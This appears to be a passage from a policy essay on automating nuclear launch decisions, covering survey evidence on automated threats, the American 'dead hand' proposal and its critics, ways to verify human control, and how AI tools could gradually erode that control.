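The MPs were therefore more willing to back down from an automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. The MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that an unprecedented automatic system would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

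Making the threat explicit had a large effect of its own. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought a nuclear launch more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. A leader could get much of the benefit by mentioning nuclear weapons, without automating anything.

Schwartz and Horowitz infer that nuclear-armed states may have an incentive to automate, though they call it "somewhat limited" because the MPs did not find automated threats more credible. They do not recommend that any state automate. Their evidence probably overstates the incentive, because participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, while a real government would have to guess. The result for MPs is also fragile, because nine points in a group of 117 is roughly ten people.

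Even with that confirmation, 42 to 47 per cent of the first sample supported crossing Putin's line. The chance that a government would cross it may differ from the level of public support, but it would surely be well above the 9 per cent at which the attacker in the example breaks even. The study is better evidence that a leader might be tempted to automate than that a leader would gain from automating.

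People in the first sample did not see Russia as significantly more threatening when its nuclear threat was automated, nor were they more willing to raise military spending. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that automation already carries a stigma. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that any nuclear threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little. They also asked respondents how dangerous Russia seemed, not how wrong its conduct was.

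By August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz were calling the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The 2025 version had mentioned international agreements as one possible remedy, but now they proposed a legally binding ban on automated launch that members would also write into national law. They also suggested that states threaten sanctions against anyone who builds such a system. They wrote that a claim to have automated launch might be believable from a leader who was losing a war and seemed desperate enough, or from an autocrat who distrusted his officers and seemed to prefer a machine that could not disobey.

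This kind of threat has to be public to work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes the film's joke that a doomsday machine is pointless "if you keep it a secret". A government that has promised human control would have to break its promise openly to make an automated threat, even as a bluff. The promise therefore constrains a government that wants to use automation to intimidate others. It has less effect on one that builds a system in secret to reassure itself, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter.

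### The proposal for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued openly for something of this kind in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Their argument began with the fear that new Russian and Chinese weapons, including hypersonic missiles and cruise missiles that are hard to detect by radar, might cut the time available to a president to six minutes at most.

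They considered three conventional responses. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place similar weapons near its rivals, hoping that shared danger would push them to negotiate.

The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for various attacks, and direct the forces to carry out its choice. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this would go beyond Perimeter, because the system would select the response from its own assessment of the attack. They also hedged, writing that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI was "no panacea", and that which option the country chose was not their main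 concern. They noted a technical problem too, since nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, the way a program can learn the board game Go.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim about warning time. Over a long distance, Russia's new gliding warhead is slower than an ordinary missile, so it gives more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles fired from near the coast are hard to detect, but argued that the United States has lived with this danger for decades. This last argument is weaker, since an old danger can still be serious, but faster software would not help much against a missile that the sensors don't detect.

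O'Brien also doubted that an automatic system would have reliable information about what was happening. Rivals feed each other false information before a war, and once fighting starts they attack sensors and communication links. In Go, both players can see every stone, but a launch system would have to determine whether a radar site had gone silent because a bomb had hit it or because a cable had failed. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College also criticised the proposal harshly, largely because it might cause an accidental launch.

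The strongest objection is that the United States can already retaliate without a machine. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack is unlikely to find them. O'Brien suggested giving their crews letters of last resort, as Britain does, or investing in mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. An adversary that expects the submarines to survive gains little by killing the president, however quickly its missiles arrive.

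Delegating to people is also dangerous, because an officer who can launch without orders might do so wrongly. But an officer can wait a day, listen to foreign radio and notice that cities are still standing, while a program can do this only if its designers thought of it.

Automation appeals to others besides Lowther and McGiffin. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider runs crisis games in which some players fear losing command of their forces. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, some gave launch authority to officers at missile sites, but in many games players wanted to automate the launch completely. They rarely specified how this would work, and players in a stressful game may not act as a government would. Still, the games suggest that people think of automating launch when they are frightened enough.

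If fear of losing the ability to retaliate is the main defensive motive, some countries would give up far more than others by keeping the promise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI dangerously the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. The United States, Britain and France all have submarines that are hard to find, so they give up little by keeping humans in control. North Korea, with a small arsenal and one leader to protect, would give up more. American policy can make this worse, since missile defences and accurate conventional weapons give rivals more reason to fear a disarming attack. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that modernising forces to survive a first strike would reduce the incentive to automate.

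Lowther softened the proposal within two months, explaining in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the original title had been meant to attract readers and that the argument was "far more nuanced". But he and McGiffin did not drop the idea. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a later article by the pair titled *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The wider debate has moved on to whether a rival might automate in order to coerce NATO, and how AI will affect the information that reaches a human decision-maker.

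### What a government could show instead of its software

No outsider can inspect launch software, and a treaty would probably not change that. Fujimoto and Benz explain that traditional arms control relies on physical measurements. For example, a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

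Reading the code might not help either, because people generally cannot understand the internal workings of advanced machine-learning systems (Lin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). Governments also have good reason not to show their code, since it could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Schneider and two colleagues ran war games in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

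Verifying human control might still be easier than understanding an AI model. An inspector would need to know only that no launch order can go out without a person's physical action, whatever the software recommends. But this is hard to prove, because a government could show inspectors a launch route that needs an officer and hide another that doesn't. A government that wants to prove it has automated its launches faces nearly the same problem, which makes threats of automatic launch harder to believe.

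Governments could offer weaker evidence that reveals less. The simplest is a published doctrine that names the steps at which a person must act. A government could publish one and not follow it, but a legislature or a rival could then ask about specific steps. Staffing is harder to fake, because launch centres need crews, shifts and training schools, and foreign intelligence services might notice if these shrank. A crew's presence would be weaker evidence of human control than its removal would be of automation, since its members might have no real power to refuse.

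A government could provide more evidence by inviting observers to a drill in which computers falsely report an attack and officers have to discover the error. This would show only that people could stop the process that day, under conditions the host had chosen. Repeated drills with unexpected faults would be more convincing.

The best evidence would probably come from exchanges about failures. If American and Chinese officers each described a false alarm and how someone caught it, they would reveal something embarrassing, which a government with no interest in human control would have little reason to do. They could begin with incidents old enough to be harmless. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems would prevent a mistaken launch now that AI is entering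 them. A government could announce that it had done such a review and list the kinds of failure it had tested for, without describing the weak points it found.

None of these confidence-building measures would catch a determined cheat. Schwartz and Horowitz think a formal ban would still be worth having, even if verification proved impossible, because a state caught breaking it would face worse consequences. Defectors, intercepted messages and leaks have exposed secret programmes before.

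### How a government could keep its word and lose control

Human control could disappear without a government breaking its promise. The military might first use a program to remove noise from satellite data. A later program could combine satellite and radar readings into a single score, which saves time but hides any disagreement between the two. Another could draft the list of strikes. The officers who once did this work by hand would retire, and their successors would never have done it without the software. Planners could then shorten the timetable to match, and a president would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

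Each tool can look harmless to someone who reviews it separately. Suppose a military adds five tools over ten years, and each makes officers 10 per cent less likely to catch a false warning. Together the five make officers 41 per cent less likely to catch one, although no reviewer approved a change of that size.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe an early example of this problem in VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly information that matched what they already believed about American aggression. The program did not make decisions or launch weapons, but its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

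Several analysts now consider this kind of erosion a bigger problem than a machine that fires by itself. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the consensus on launch decisions draws attention away from the false confidence AI may create in the information leaders receive. Erskine and Miller (2026) write that AI is increasingly infiltrating governments' decisions about whether to go to war. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre wrote in War on the Rocks in 2024 that "merely having humans in the loop will not be enough". In a 2026 follow-up there, they called China's agreement with the United States "a valuable first step" but said much work remained.

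Stigma is of little use here because nobody has to propose anything shocking. An official would be ridiculed for asking to replace the president with a computer but would get funding for a better noise filter.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that future agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A military could, for example, require that warning officers always see the original satellite and radar readings, and that no single program processes both. It could make crews practise regularly with the AI tools switched off. It could also review all the tools together whenever it adds one, which would expose the 41 per cent loss that five separate reviews missed.

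### Telling a norm that holds from one that nobody has tested

The best evidence of a norm would come from situations where a state has to give something up to keep the promise, since good behaviour alone does not prove that a norm exists.

| Sign | Why it would count | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A government that fears for its leaders' survival rejects automation and cites the promise | It gives up something it has reason to want | No public case |
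| A military withdraws a useful tool because officers could no longer check its output | The promise affects equipment as well as speeches | No public case |
| A government criticises an ally or partner for an automated threat | It pays a diplomatic price to defend the rule | No, as no such threat is known |
| People who suggest automation feel they have to excuse themselves | They expect others to disapprove | Yes, though only among analysts |
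| A new administration repeats its predecessor's promise | The promise survives a change of leader, at little cost | Yes, the United States in October 2025 |

Lowther's reply to his critics comes closest to the kind of excuse that Finnemore and Sikkink look for. He wrote that the reaction had been mostly critical, and he distanced the argument from its title. But many of the objections were practical and would weaken if the software improved or the submarines became easier to find. O'Brien added an objection that would still apply, writing that humans must continue to make decisions about so many deaths whatever the threat.

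A crisis like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey would be a harder test. If Russia announced that a computer would answer any NATO attack with nuclear weapons, NATO governments would condemn it whether or not they believed in the norm, because they would be the targets. China, however, would risk losing a partner by criticising Russia. If it did so anyway, and quoted the words that Xi accepted in Lima, it would be taking that risk to uphold a rule it had given up almost nothing to adopt.
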